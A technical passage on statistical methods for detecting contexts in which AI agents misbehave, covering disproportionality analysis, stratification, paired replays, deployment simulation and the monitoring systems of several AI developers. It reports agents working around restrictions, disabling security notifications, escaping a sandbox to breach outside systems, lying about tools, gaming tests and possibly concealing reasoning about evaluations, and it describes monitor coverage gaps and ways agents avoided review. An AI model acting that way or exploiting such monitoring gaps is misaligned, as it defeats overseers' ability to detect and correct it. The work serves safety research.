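Manglik and colleagues checked the reports against the evidence and found that all 951 traces cited for SpreadsheetBench and Humanity's Last Exam existed. Only 62% of the quotations for SpreadsheetBench and 41% for Humanity's Last Exam matched the cited traces word for word; the rest may be paraphrases. Every figure that the researchers could recompute from recorded labels was correct. In the example about silent computation failures, this confirms the count of 112 incorrect runs but not the figure of 94, because a model classified runs as having the problem.

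In another check, a model read up to three cited traces for each finding and judged whether they supported it. It rated about 82% of the findings from all systems as fully supported. Manglik and colleagues then removed the unsupported findings from Insights Generator's reports on APEX-Agents, but the judges preferred the unfiltered versions in 13 of 16 comparisons. A high rating from such a judge is therefore weak evidence that the findings are true.

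Rare harm is a problem for the Scouts too. A random sample of 200 runs of the coding agent has a 2% chance of containing a harmful one. A monitor would need to label the harmful runs first, and the Scouts could then read all 102. Cost is another obstacle. On the two easier benchmarks, Insights Generator cost about 16 cents per trace, or $160,000 for a million runs if the cost scaled proportionally. At its 2024 price, Clio would cost about $500 for a million conversations, though chats are usually shorter than agent traces.

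### Reports without a count of uses

Sometimes only reports of problems are available, with no collection of ordinary traces. Drug regulators are in this position because doctors and patients send them reports of suspected side effects, but nobody reports the many patients who took a drug and were fine. In their standard method, disproportionality analysis, regulators check whether a particular side effect makes up a larger share of the reports for one drug than of the reports for other drugs.

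The same calculation applies to agents. Suppose companies have filed 10,000 reports of problems with the coding agent. Most are about ordinary faults, such as slow runs or wrong answers, and 112 are about harmful actions.

| | Harm | Other problem | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| In C | 12 | 188 | 200 |
| Outside C | 100 | 9,700 | 9,800 |

With a, b, c and d for the four counts, read row by row, the reporting odds ratio is

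ROR = (a / b) / (c / d) = (12 × 9,700) / (188 × 100) ≈ 6.2.

*Infectious Complications and Toxicities of the Teclistamab Plus Daratumumab Combination*, a study of two cancer drugs, gives the usual confidence interval. The standard error of the logarithm of the ROR is

√(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d) = √(1/12 + 1/188 + 1/100 + 1/9,700) ≈ 0.314.

Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors and converting back gives a 95% interval from 3.3 to 11.5. Most of the uncertainty comes from having only 12 reports. That study treats a side effect as a signal if there are at least three reports and the lower limit is above 1. *Pharmacovigilance Insights into Ibuprofen's Neuropsychiatric Safety* cites a European threshold of five reports. C meets both criteria. A program can repeat the calculation for every pair of context and problem without a prior hypothesis, but the results then need the usual correction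 for multiple tests.

The reports don't include the number of runs, so the ROR of 6.2 does not mean that harm is about six times as likely in C. The same 10,000 reports are compatible with very different rates of harm. In the next table, we assume a million runs in total and vary only how many took place in C.

| Runs in C | Reported harm per 10,000 runs in C | Reported harm per 10,000 runs outside C | Ratio |
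|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 12.0 | 1.0 | 12 |
| 107,000 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1 |
| 200,000 | 0.6 | 1.25 | 0.5 |

The ROR is 6.2 in every row, though C is twelve times as dangerous in the first row and half as dangerous in the last. In the last row, C has less harm but even fewer reports of other problems, so harm makes up a larger share of a small number of reports. Perhaps the agent works better on live servers, or busy operations staff don't report minor faults. If staff reported half as many of those faults, the ROR would double with no change in the harm.

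The opposite error is also possible. If C tripled every kind of problem, a and b would both triple and the ROR would be 1, so this method would miss a context in which the agent is worse at everything by the same factor.

*Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* warns against reading these ratios as risks. Researchers found a moderate to weak correlation between the ratios and relative risks from proper studies of the same drugs. The guide accepts using the ratios to set priorities only when no better data exist.

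A company that keeps only flagged sessions can still check whether deleted databases make up an unusual share of the flags from live servers. It should also start counting the runs in each context every day. These counts contain no prompts or code, and they would let the company calculate failure rates from the next year's reports.

### Finding violations and comparing rates

The methods need different information, and each has its own blind spots.

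| Method | Harm labels | Recorded context | Prior hypothesis | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup discovery | Needed | Needed | None, beyond the list of features | Contexts that nobody recorded |
| Slice discovery | Needed | Not needed | None | Slices with few failures |
| Clio and its successors | Not needed | Needed only to compare contexts | None, but the analyst chooses the questions | Rare behaviour and small groups |
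| Hodoscope | Not needed | Needed to define the groups | Which groups to compare | Behaviour that is rare or equally common in all groups |
| Insights Generator | Optional | Optional | None, only a general question | Patterns absent from the Scouts' samples |
| Disproportionality analysis | Needed for each report | Needed for each report | None | Unreported harm, and contexts that make every problem more common |

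Developers often judge such tools by how many violations they find, which is reasonable if the aim is to repair faults. But a longer list of violations is not evidence that the violations depend on context. Suppose the agent does harm in 1 of every 1,000 runs, both on live servers and on test machines, and there are 100,000 runs of each kind, so each group has 100 harmful runs. A search tool starts from an odd trace on a live server, searches for similar traces, and finds 80 of the 100 harmful runs there. A routine audit of the test machines finds 20. The developer now has five times as many violations as the audit alone found. Four fifths of them are on live servers, but only because of where the tool searched, since the rates are equal.

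Tools that direct attention to suspicious clusters create this imbalance by design, to save effort. To compare rates, the developer has to apply the same check to all runs or to random samples from both groups. The developer can still use the 80 violations to write a rule that recognises the harmful action, then run that rule over all 200,000 traces. If the rule catches 90% of the harm in both groups, it will find about 90 cases in each, and the apparent concentration on live servers will disappear.

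## Telling a cause from a coincidence

If a difference between contexts persists when the developer checks all runs the same way, and appears again in new runs, it is probably not due to chance. But the context might not change how the agent behaves. Runs in that context may be riskier for another reason, or the monitor may flag the same behavior more often there.

### Contexts with different tasks

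Suppose the coding agent does harm in 4 of every 1,000 long tasks and 1 of every 1,000 short ones, whoever the customer is. Customer A's tasks are 80% long and customer B's are 20% long. With 10,000 tasks each, the expected numbers of harmful runs are:

| | Customer A | Customer B |
|---|---|---|
| Long tasks | 32 of 8,000 (4 per 1,000) | 8 of 2,000 (4 per 1,000) |
| Short tasks | 2 of 2,000 (1 per 1,000) | 8 of 8,000 (1 per 1,000) |
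| All tasks | 34 of 10,000 (3.4 per 1,000) | 16 of 10,000 (1.6 per 1,000) |

Customer A's overall rate of harmful runs is about 2.1 times the other customer's. Chance would split 50 harmful runs this unevenly less than 2% of the time, so the difference is statistically significant, and A's runs do go wrong more often. But the agent treats the two customers alike. The customer appears to matter because task length is a confounder, meaning that it affects the harm and also differs between the contexts.

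Stratification removes this effect by comparing the customers separately within each task length. The ratio is 1 for long tasks and 1 for short ones. To combine the strata into a single figure, statisticians often use the Mantel–Haenszel ratio

Σ (a × n_B / N) / Σ (b × n_A / N),

where a and b are the harmful runs of A and B in a stratum, n_A and n_B are their total runs there, and N = n_A + n_B. For this table it is (6.4 + 1.6) / (6.4 + 1.6) = 1.

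An imbalance can also hide a real dependence. Suppose A's instructions are so vague that the agent does twice as much harm for A as for B, on both short and long tasks. But now only 20% of A's tasks are long, compared with 80% of B's.

| | Customer A | Customer B |
|---|---|---|
| Long tasks | 16 of 2,000 (8 per 1,000) | 32 of 8,000 (4 per 1,000) |
| Short tasks | 16 of 8,000 (2 per 1,000) | 2 of 2,000 (1 per 1,000) |
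| All tasks | 32 of 10,000 (3.2 per 1,000) | 34 of 10,000 (3.4 per 1,000) |

A developer who looked only at the bottom row would conclude that the agent was slightly safer for A. The Mantel–Haenszel ratio gives the correct value, 2.

Stratifying by the wrong feature can introduce errors too. If A's vague instructions make the agent wander off task, its runs get longer, and the added length is part of how the instructions cause failures. Comparing only runs of equal length would then remove some of the effect the developer wants to measure. It is safer to stratify by features the agent can't influence, such as the size of the codebase when the run starts.

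The developer can stratify only by recorded features, but can still limit what an unrecorded one could explain. To account for the tripled rate in context C by itself, a yes-or-no feature would have to make harm at least three times as likely and be at least three times as common in C as elsewhere. Task length could meet both conditions, but a feature that raises the risk by only half could not explain the tripling, however unevenly it was distributed.

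Stratification also leaves few harmful runs in each stratum. Ten yes-or-no features create 1,024 strata, and the running example has only three harmful runs in C. A regression model can adjust for many features at once, but it requires an assumption about how their effects combine.

The date is a common confounder because many other things change over time. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical misbehaviour in ChatGPT varied more during one model's deployment than from one model to the next. They warn that OpenAI updated system prompts and made other adjustments during those deployments. A developer who saw harm rise in March would therefore not know whether the cause was the users, the prompt or something else that changed that month.

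### When the monitor treats contexts differently

A monitor that flags the same act more readily in one context creates a correlation even if the agent's behavior doesn't change. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, contains a likely example. On a set of difficult prompts about hate speech, GPT-5.5 gave acceptable answers 86.8% of the time, down from 94.3% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI found that the low score came from requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow. Breaking those results down by task would have shown a strong but false correlation between translation and harm.

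GPT-5.5 appeared to invent facts more often than GPT-5.4 in ordinary conversations, but OpenAI suspected a similar problem with this comparison. Removing personal details from the conversations may cause false alarms, and may do so more often for one model than the other.

To check for such errors, people need to label a sample of acts from both contexts without seeing the monitor's verdicts or the name of the context. The developer then calculates the monitor's error rates for each context. In a more sensitive test, the developer puts the same harmful act into two versions of a trace that differ only in, say, the customer's name, and compares how often the monitor flags each.

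Hiding the context from the labellers works only if the definition of harm doesn't depend on that context. Deleting a database may be harmless on a test machine and disastrous on a live server. If "harm" means damage to live data, it will correlate with live servers partly by definition. The labellers should record what the agent did, such as "deleted files that the task did not mention", and assess the consequences separately.

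A monitor can score well overall and still do poorly on some kinds of transcript. OpenAI ran the monitor for its own coding agents ten times on each of 21 real transcripts that its staff had rated at severity 3 on a scale from 0 to 4. The monitor gave a rating of at least 3 in 97.6% of runs. On 63 borderline transcripts, the figure was 69%. OpenAI also removed the descriptions of the types of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions, one at a time, to imitate a type that nobody had anticipated. The monitor then rated fewer than half of the severe cases at 3 or above, although it rated 95% of them at 2 or above.

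OpenAI's reviewers mainly read transcripts rated 3 or 4. If two contexts produce misbehaviour at the same rate, but the first produces mostly familiar kinds and the second unfamiliar ones, the reviewers would see about twice as many cases from the first. Twenty-one transcripts are too few to divide among contexts, so this test can't show whether the monitor works equally well in all of them.

### Changing one feature and running the agent again

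An experiment can control for confounders that nobody has recorded. In a paired replay, the developer runs the agent twice from the same recorded starting point, changing one feature of the context between runs. The task, tools and files are the same in both runs, so they can't explain a difference in the results.

Suppose the developer takes 200 starting points and writes two versions of the instructions for each, describing the machine as a live server in one and as a test machine in the other. The outcome is whether the agent tries to delete files that the task did not mention.

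| | Attempt when told "test machine" | No attempt when told "test machine" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt when told "live server" | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| No attempt when told "live server" | 6 | 164 | 170 |
| Total | 18 | 182 | 200 |

The agent attempted a deletion in 15% of the live-server runs and 9% of the others, a difference of 6 percentage points. The 176 pairs in which both runs had the same outcome provide no evidence about the direction of the effect. Of the other 24 pairs, 18 had a deletion attempt only in the live-server run and 6 only in the other run. If the wording made no difference, each of these pairs would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would have a probability of about 2.3%. This calculation is called McNemar's test.

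The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 1 to 11 percentage points. The p-value would have been about 6.5% if the same totals had come from 400 unrelated starting points. Pairing helped because some tasks make the agent more likely to delete files under either wording, and a paired comparison removes that variation.

Pairing helps much less when harm is very rare. With rates of 3 and 1 in 10,000, only about 4 pairs in 10,000 would have different outcomes, so the developer would need about 72,000 pairs for a reliable result. That is nearly as many runs as comparing two separate groups would take. A paired experiment is therefore more practical for near misses, such as these attempted deletions, than for the harm itself.

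The developer has to run both the original and the changed version again. If they compared a changed replay with the original harmful run, the harm might disappear by chance alone.

The developer also has to change the feature they want to know about. In this experiment, the developer changes what the agent reads about the machine but not the machine itself. A longer system prompt could also have an effect regardless of its content. For example, GPT-OSS-120B solved more programming problems when given any of the descriptions of the developer. A third version with a neutral sentence of the same length would show how much of the effect comes from adding text alone.

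OpenAI's post *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026) describes a clean version of this design, used to study how the o3 model came to reason about tests. In one version of a question-and-answer task, the model learned that scoring above a threshold would block its deployment, and in the other, that scoring below the same threshold would. As training went on, the model reasoned more and more about being in an evaluation, but only in the version that gave it a reason to do badly on purpose. The two versions differed in a single instruction, so the incentive was almost certainly responsible.

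In live use, the developer can't run the same task twice for a customer, but can assign a feature at random. For example, a coin toss could decide whether each run gets an extra warning about deleting files. With enough runs, the two groups will be similar in task length, customer and everything else, including features nobody thought to record. The developer can't assign some contexts, such as the customer's country, and giving randomly chosen agents access to live servers would be irresponsible. But the developer can still withhold a permission or add a safeguard at random and see whether harm falls.

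A factorial design tests several features together by using all their combinations. For the agent that causes trouble when its instructions don't match its machine, two kinds of instructions and two kinds of machines make four combinations. The developer might run each one 200 times in a closed environment and find that the agent attempts a deletion in 12% of the mismatched runs and 4% of the matched ones. In this example, neither feature has an effect on its own.

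The rate is higher when the instructions don't match the machine. Switching from live-server to test-machine instructions raises the rate by 8 points on a live server and lowers it by 8 points on a test machine. This interaction, a 16-point difference between the two effects, has a standard error of about 3.8 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The standard error for either feature alone is half as large, so an interaction takes about four times as many runs to detect as a single-feature effect of the same size.

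A full design with ten features has 1,024 combinations. Statisticians often test only a carefully chosen fraction of them, but then some interactions can't be distinguished from the effects of single features. Testing a fraction is reasonable when interactions are small, but it is a bad choice when the developer suspects a mismatch like this.

### Regenerating ChatGPT conversations

OpenAI has run the largest published replays of this kind, but it changes the model and keeps the context fixed. Its researchers described such "production evaluations" in December 2025, and OpenAI now calls the method deployment simulation. In the simulations by Williams and colleagues, the new model responds to a random sample of de-identified past conversations, and another model grades the responses for misbehaviour. After the release, the researchers apply the same graders to real conversations and compare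 the misbehaviour rates with those from the simulation.

Their main test covered 20 categories for GPT-5.4. The table shows six of them, in cases per 100,000 responses. The forecasts come from GPT-5.4's responses to conversations that users had with GPT-5.2.

| Misbehaviour | Real rate for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
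| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Claiming real-world experiences | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 |
| Inventing facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), forecasts for the company's recent models were typically off by a factor of 1.5, and the worst errors were roughly ten times larger. The method predicted almost exactly how often GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools, a rate that had tripled since GPT-5.2. But it also predicted that GPT-5.4 would invent facts half as often as GPT-5.2, when it actually did so more often.

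Across three releases, forecast and actual rates of misbehaviour had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others, so repeating the previous model's rates would probably give a high correlation too.

Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that simulation would do better than that simple forecast, but it was more accurate in only 11 of the 20 categories and no better on average (p = 0.66). Simulation was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Those changes matter most, but a developer can't use simulation only for those categories because nobody knows which they are until after the release.

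Simulation was more accurate than OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts chosen because earlier models handled them badly. It correctly predicted the direction of 12 of the 13 large changes in disallowed content over three releases, while the existing tests predicted 7. Its estimates were also closer to GPT-5.4's actual rates in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047).

The p-value for the last result changed twice. It was 0.13 with the original forecasts, which were made before GPT-5.4's release. The researchers improved the simulation after the release but before looking at the real rates, and the p-value fell to 0.006. After seeing the real rates, they corrected an error that had made the difficult prompts look worse, and it rose to 0.047. They say nobody should treat this as confirmation. The method looks promising, but it still needs a successful test with forecasts fixed before release.

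Williams and colleagues also looked for the source of the errors by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. A perfect replay would reproduce the real rates, so any gap beyond chance must come from the simulation. Most of the largest errors came from the simulation, and without its faults the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Any replay experiment needs a control like this, with nothing deliberately changed, to show whether replaying alters the agent's behaviour.

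OpenAI has since improved its comparison by simulating both GPT-5.6 Sol and its predecessor, GPT-5.5, on the same kind of conversations (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026). A fault in the simulation that affects both models equally then has little effect on the comparison. The results suggested that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of responses, while harmful responses about mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI used a 10% significance level without correcting for multiple comparisons, so either change could be a coincidence. It could not check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation too much.

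The same approach works without private data, though less well. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 respond to 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. According to OpenAI's companion post, WildChat may contain fewer sensitive uses because people chose to share their conversations. An outside auditor could still use it to compare two models roughly.

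### Tools and long runs

An agent's starting point is harder to restore than a conversation. The websites it visited may have changed, a server may be gone, and a new model with real access could cause damage during the test. OpenAI therefore used another language model to simulate the tools when it replayed about 120,000 runs by its employees' coding agents. It gave the simulating model the tool results from the original run, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services.

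A separate model, GPT-5.4, tried to tell the simulated runs from the real ones. The simulation passed as the real run only 11.6% of the time with little help, but 49.5% of the time with all the additional information, where 50% would mean the judge was guessing. This is a good result, although a better judge might notice more. The sample also contained only runs for which OpenAI had the complete code, so it may have left out the messiest environments.

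Imitating tool results works worst when the new run departs from the recorded one, because the stored results are then less relevant. This is a problem for experiments on context because a feature that matters will change what the agent does. If only one version departs from the recording, it will also receive more invented tool results, which may themselves cause differences between the versions.

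OpenAI avoids much of the divergence by regenerating only the last turn. Regenerating several turns in early experiments did not clearly improve its estimates. But when only the last turn is regenerated, another model has made most of the choices in the replay. If an older model always gave up when it met a restriction, the recordings contain few situations in which a more persistent model has already spent an hour looking for a way around it. The failures of OpenAI's long-running model developed over sequences of steps like that.

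A similar problem arises when the developer changes the system prompt in the middle of a run. The agent's earlier actions still reflect the old prompt, which may weaken the effect of the new one. Restarting the run avoids this, but it gives the two runs more time to diverge for unrelated reasons.

OpenAI says its method can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If an agent's runs are twenty messages long and one run in 10,000 contains a single harmful message, the rate is exactly at that limit.

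For the GPT-5.5 report, OpenAI had both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 continue from the same points in coding runs. Severity-3 misbehaviour occurred in 0.01% of cases for both models, but GPT-5.5 showed slightly more low-severity misbehaviour in several categories. OpenAI then grouped the flagged runs by the user's situation and the harmful action. Some of the clearest increases occurred when the user had only asked a question and GPT-5.5 acted anyway, or when it treated existing work as its own.

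This comparison comes close to a search for contextual correlates, and the shared starting points are fairly convincing evidence that the change of model was responsible. It does not show that asking a question is a risky context, because OpenAI did not report how many harmless runs also involved asking one.

### Models that recognise a test

Replays also mislead if the model realises it is in one and behaves better. Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's awareness of being tested in three ways. Separate copies of the model read complete conversations and judged whether each came from a test. Monitors searched the model's written reasoning for remarks about being in an alignment evaluation, or more generally for "metagaming", which means reasoning about how someone might score or supervise the model's behaviour.

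| | Real ChatGPT use | Simulated deployment | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Mentions an alignment evaluation | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0% to 26.8% |
| Metagaming in written reasoning | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84% to 76% |

By these measures, a replayed conversation looks almost the same to the model as a real one. The conventional tests were often recognizable as tests from their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to create a file called solution.py.

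None of these measures captures awareness that the model has but doesn't write down. The first shows what a copy of the model can work out when asked, not whether the model noticed during the task. The other two depend on the model reasoning openly. OpenAI's post on metagaming illustrates this problem using a task that tempts the model to falsify a log. Between the end of o3's capability training and its release, metagaming on this task fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of samples, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had learned not to write down its reasoning about the test.

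If a model behaves better than in real use because both versions of a paired replay look like tests, the developer will underestimate the harm and probably also the difference between contexts. The problem is worse if only one version looks like a test, because the experiment can then create a difference that doesn't exist in real use. The example with 200 starting points has this weakness, since the words "test machine" may suggest to the agent that someone is testing it. The developer should ask a copy of the model to classify runs from both versions as tests or real use, and choose another wording if the share labeled as tests differs between versions.

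### New tasks with the same suspected cause

A developer can also build new tasks that share the suspected cause and little else, instead of replaying an old run. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma et al., 2026) automates this for coding, office and customer service agents. When an agent fails a task, a language model writes down the mistake, the condition that triggered it and a correction. The system then builds "sibling" tasks that keep the trigger but change the subject, data or file format. For example, if an agent calculated a total from a spreadsheet but stopped without saving the report, a sibling task might require it to query a database and save the result.

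The explanation counts as describing a general habit of the agent if at least three siblings were tested and the same mistake recurred in at least two thirds of them. Of the 119 explanations that reached this stage, 20 passed. In 48 cases the mistake did not recur in any sibling, in 26 it recurred too rarely, and the other 25 had too few siblings to judge. Plausible explanations of single failures are evidently often wrong, or true only of the original task.

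ProbeAgent then groups similar failures and writes a description of each group. The description has to fit every failure in the group and exclude the 15 most similar failures outside it. "Stops without delivering the required file" should cover the spreadsheet example but not a run in which the agent tried to save the file and got an error. For each of 30 failures, two people judged whether the assigned description fit and whether a similar description from another group did. On average, they accepted 90% of the assigned descriptions and rejected 83% of the alternatives.

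These contrasts make the descriptions more precise, but they don't show that the trigger matters. The contrasting examples are all failures too, and every sibling task contains the trigger. An agent that forgot to save a third of its files regardless of the instructions would pass the test as easily as one that forgot only under the suspected condition. To distinguish the two, the developer would have to add siblings without the trigger, making the test an ordinary experiment.

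The rule is also unsuitable for weak dependences. ProbeAgent runs each task three times and counts a sibling as showing the mistake if it occurs in any run. With three siblings, a mistake that happens in 30% of runs would qualify as a habit 73% of the time. A mistake that happens in 5% of runs would occur in none of the siblings 63% of the time, and Huang and colleagues would classify it as specific to the original task.

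Building new contexts is also error-prone. In 1,451 attempts to build a task, automatic checks rejected 349 candidates, and a reviewing model then rejected another 638. The most common fault was a shortcut that let an agent pass without doing the intended work. A developer who skipped this review could easily mistake a broken task for a dangerous context.

Some tools claim to find causes without rerunning anything. *From Noisy Traces to Root Causes* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that analyzes an agent's code to find which parts depend on which, then works backwards through a failed trace and discards steps that could not have influenced the failure. This can suggest that a crash at step 50 resulted from a bad plan at step 5, but it can't show that a better plan would have prevented the crash.

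Chang and colleagues used these diagnoses to rewrite agents' instructions, and success on one set of programming problems rose from 42.5% to 58.5%. The diagnoses were clearly useful, but better instructions can help even if they address the wrong cause.

### Correlations that are useful anyway

A developer who only wants to know where to look for failures doesn't need to know their cause. For one study, OpenAI had AI judges search past ChatGPT conversations for ones in which the user's mood had worsened. These conversations were roughly twice as likely as others to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave. The violations probably caused the bad moods rather than the other way round, but a reviewer who reads these conversations first will still find about twice as many violations per hour.

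The reviewer should also read conversations in which moods don't worsen. If moods worsen in 5% of conversations, about 90% of the violations will be in the other 95%.

The same applies to customer A, whose tasks are mostly long. Its runs deserve more attention because they go wrong more often, whatever the reason. But the correlation lasts only as long as A keeps sending long tasks. If A switches to short tasks, the extra attention will be wasted, and a new customer with long tasks will get too little of it.

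Preventing the harm requires knowing its cause. If task length is responsible, splitting A's tasks into smaller ones may help, but rewriting A's instructions won't. The bank has a similar choice with context C. The correlation alone is enough reason to read more of the traces from live servers, but taking the agent off those servers would be expensive, so the bank should first have evidence from an experiment that the servers affect how often the agent fails.

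## Monitoring live agents across contexts

If the bank reads more traces from its live servers, it will find more harm there, even if the agent is no more dangerous there. Companies that monitor millions of agent runs also concentrate their reviews on the traffic that worries them most. They can still compare contexts fairly if they record the probability that each run is selected for review.

### What three developers monitor

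OpenAI reported in March 2026 that it monitored 99.9% of its employees' coding-agent traffic. The monitor, GPT-5.4 Thinking, read everything the agent had seen and done, including its written reasoning, and the more serious cases went to people within 30 minutes. According to IT Brief Australia, the system had covered tens of millions of trajectories in five months. No real conversation reached the highest severity level, but about 1,000 conversations set off moderate alerts, many of them in OpenAI's deliberate tests.

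OpenAI said its models worked around restrictions too readily, especially when a user's request inadvertently encouraged this. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a related failure. A user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent interpreted this to include security notifications and disabled them.

The wording of a request may therefore be a contextual correlate, but OpenAI gave no failure rates for requests with and without such wording. It probably has enough runs to calculate them. Suppose 500 of the alerts from 20 million runs were real, a rate of 1 in 40,000. By the earlier sample-size formula, about 15 million runs would be enough to detect a tripled rate in a context with 1% of the traffic. Somebody would also have to label the wording in a random sample of harmless runs.

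The 0.1% of traffic that went unmonitored came mostly from unusual or local setups, so a context that makes up less than 0.1% of the traffic could have had no monitoring at all. The 99.9% coverage figure also applied only to coding traffic. The July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face began in internal cybersecurity evaluations, where OpenAI had not switched on its misalignment monitors.

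OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, describes a larger system. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) explains its four layers, which OpenAI numbers from zero:

- Layer 0 consists of activation probes, small classifiers that read the model's internal activations. OpenAI tuned them to catch as many cases as possible, at the cost of false alarms. It also passes on a random 5% of the traffic that they don't flag.
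- In layer 1, a reviewing model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use.
- In layer 2, an investigating agent can read the agent's whole history and run code in an isolated environment.
- In layer 3, which OpenAI uses for sensitive workloads, an automated investigation compares the transcript with network logs and other records before deciding whether to alert a person.

OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident with these monitors running. They raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox. In the real incident, Hugging Face's systems were breached more than 30 hours after that point. Nobody outside OpenAI has published a check of this result. The result suggests the monitors would have been useful, but a replay of one known incident can't show how many unknown ones they miss.

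Frontier training runs and internal traffic from the Codex coding agent skip the probes and go straight to the reviewing model, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* (2026). Only alerts from frontier training can reach staff at any hour. Alerts from other traffic go out only during working hours, and OpenAI has switched them off for internal Codex traffic because of false alarms. Counting only the cases that alerts brought to people's attention would therefore make agents look safer at night, and safest in internal Codex traffic, even if they failed just as often there.

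The chance of a false alarm also rises with the number of checks per run. The reviewing model checks Codex at the end of each turn and at certain points within longer turns. If each check of a harmless run has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, a run with 20 checks has about a 2% chance of at least one. Long runs would then look more dangerous than short ones unless OpenAI also compared the alarm rate per check.

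OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) reports that the company now monitors its frontier models in every internal deployment that uses tools and in most internal and external settings overall. For customers, the system monitors tool use by models above OpenAI's critical cybersecurity threshold. It can pause a conversation, and business customers can receive the alerts automatically, but it does not routinely pass cases to OpenAI's reviewers. The bank could link these alerts to its own record of the context.

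In June, Google DeepMind published a plan for monitoring Google's internal agents. Shah and Flynn (2026) explain in *Securing the future of AI agents* that the plan treats an agent as a possible insider threat, like an employee with office access who may not be trustworthy. A trusted AI system reviews the agent's reasoning and actions. It can review reversible, low-risk actions afterwards, but the plan calls for blocking the most dangerous ones before the agent carries them out.

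A prototype has reviewed a million coding tasks and classified each flagged event by type of threat. Most flagged events came from misunderstandings or overeagerness, not hostile intent. Shah and Flynn give no rates by task or team. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) found no published outside review of DeepMind's system, whereas METR has tested parts of OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems.

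DeepMind measures its monitoring by coverage (the share of traffic it monitors), recall (the share of misbehaviour it catches) and response time. The first two determine how a real difference between contexts appears in the data:

ratio of found cases per run = true risk ratio × ratio of coverage × ratio of recall.

An overall coverage or recall figure can't show whether the last two ratios are 1, so DeepMind would need to calculate both for each context. Monitoring can also cover less traffic than intended. METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's earlier system and found that about 10% of the Codex traffic OpenAI meant to monitor between May and July may have gone unreviewed. They also found ways for agents to avoid or delay review, most of which OpenAI says it has fixed.

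Anthropic's sampling rates differ far more between kinds of traffic. The table is based on ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report. The last column shows how many similar cases each detected case represents, assuming that the monitor catches every case it reads.

| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share sampled | Cases represented by each one found |
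|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs with written reasoning, common agent software | Output only | 100% | 1 |
| Other outputs with written reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% | 20 |
| High-impact tool calls, common coding agents | Input and output | 25% | 4 |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Input and output | 0.2% | 500 |
| Everything else | Input and output | 0.02%, applied inconsistently | 5,000 at best |

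The cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating all occurred in traffic sampled at 0.2%. The traffic in the first two rows was also checked by a different monitor, which can't see the system prompt unless the output mentions it. In one incident with Anthropic's Mythos 5 model, METR found that a monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about 50% when it couldn't. Two equally harmful contexts could therefore have very different flag rates if the record included the reasoning in only one of them.

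### Correcting for unequal review

Suppose 200,000 of a million runs use live servers, and 1 run in 1,000 is harmful whether or not it uses them. The developer reviews a random 20% of the live-server runs and a random 5% of the rest, and the reviewers recognise every harmful run they review.

| | Live servers | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 200,000 | 800,000 |
| Harmful runs | 200 | 800 |
| Runs reviewed | 40,000 | 40,000 |
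| Harmful runs found | 40 | 40 |
| Found per 10,000 runs | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Weight of each found case | 5 | 20 |
| Estimated harmful runs | 200 | 800 |
| Estimated harm per 10,000 runs | 10 | 10 |

The fifth row makes live servers look four times as dangerous, but the difference comes entirely from the review rates. To remove it, the developer gives each found case a weight of one divided by its chance of review. If harmful run i had a chance πᵢ of review, then

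estimated harmful runs = Σ 1/πᵢ,

where the sum covers the harmful runs that reviewers found. A harmful run enters the sum with probability πᵢ and adds 1/πᵢ when it does, so it contributes exactly 1 on average. Statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, or inverse-probability weighting.

In this table, the developer could get the same answer by dividing the number of cases found by the number of runs reviewed in each context. Weighting is necessary when the chance of review varies within a context, as it does when a probe sends suspicious runs to the next layer.

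Weighting doesn't add precision, because the estimate of 800 harmful runs elsewhere still depends on 40 cases. The 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio is about 0.65 to 1.55, so these reviews rule out a fourfold difference but not a 30% difference.

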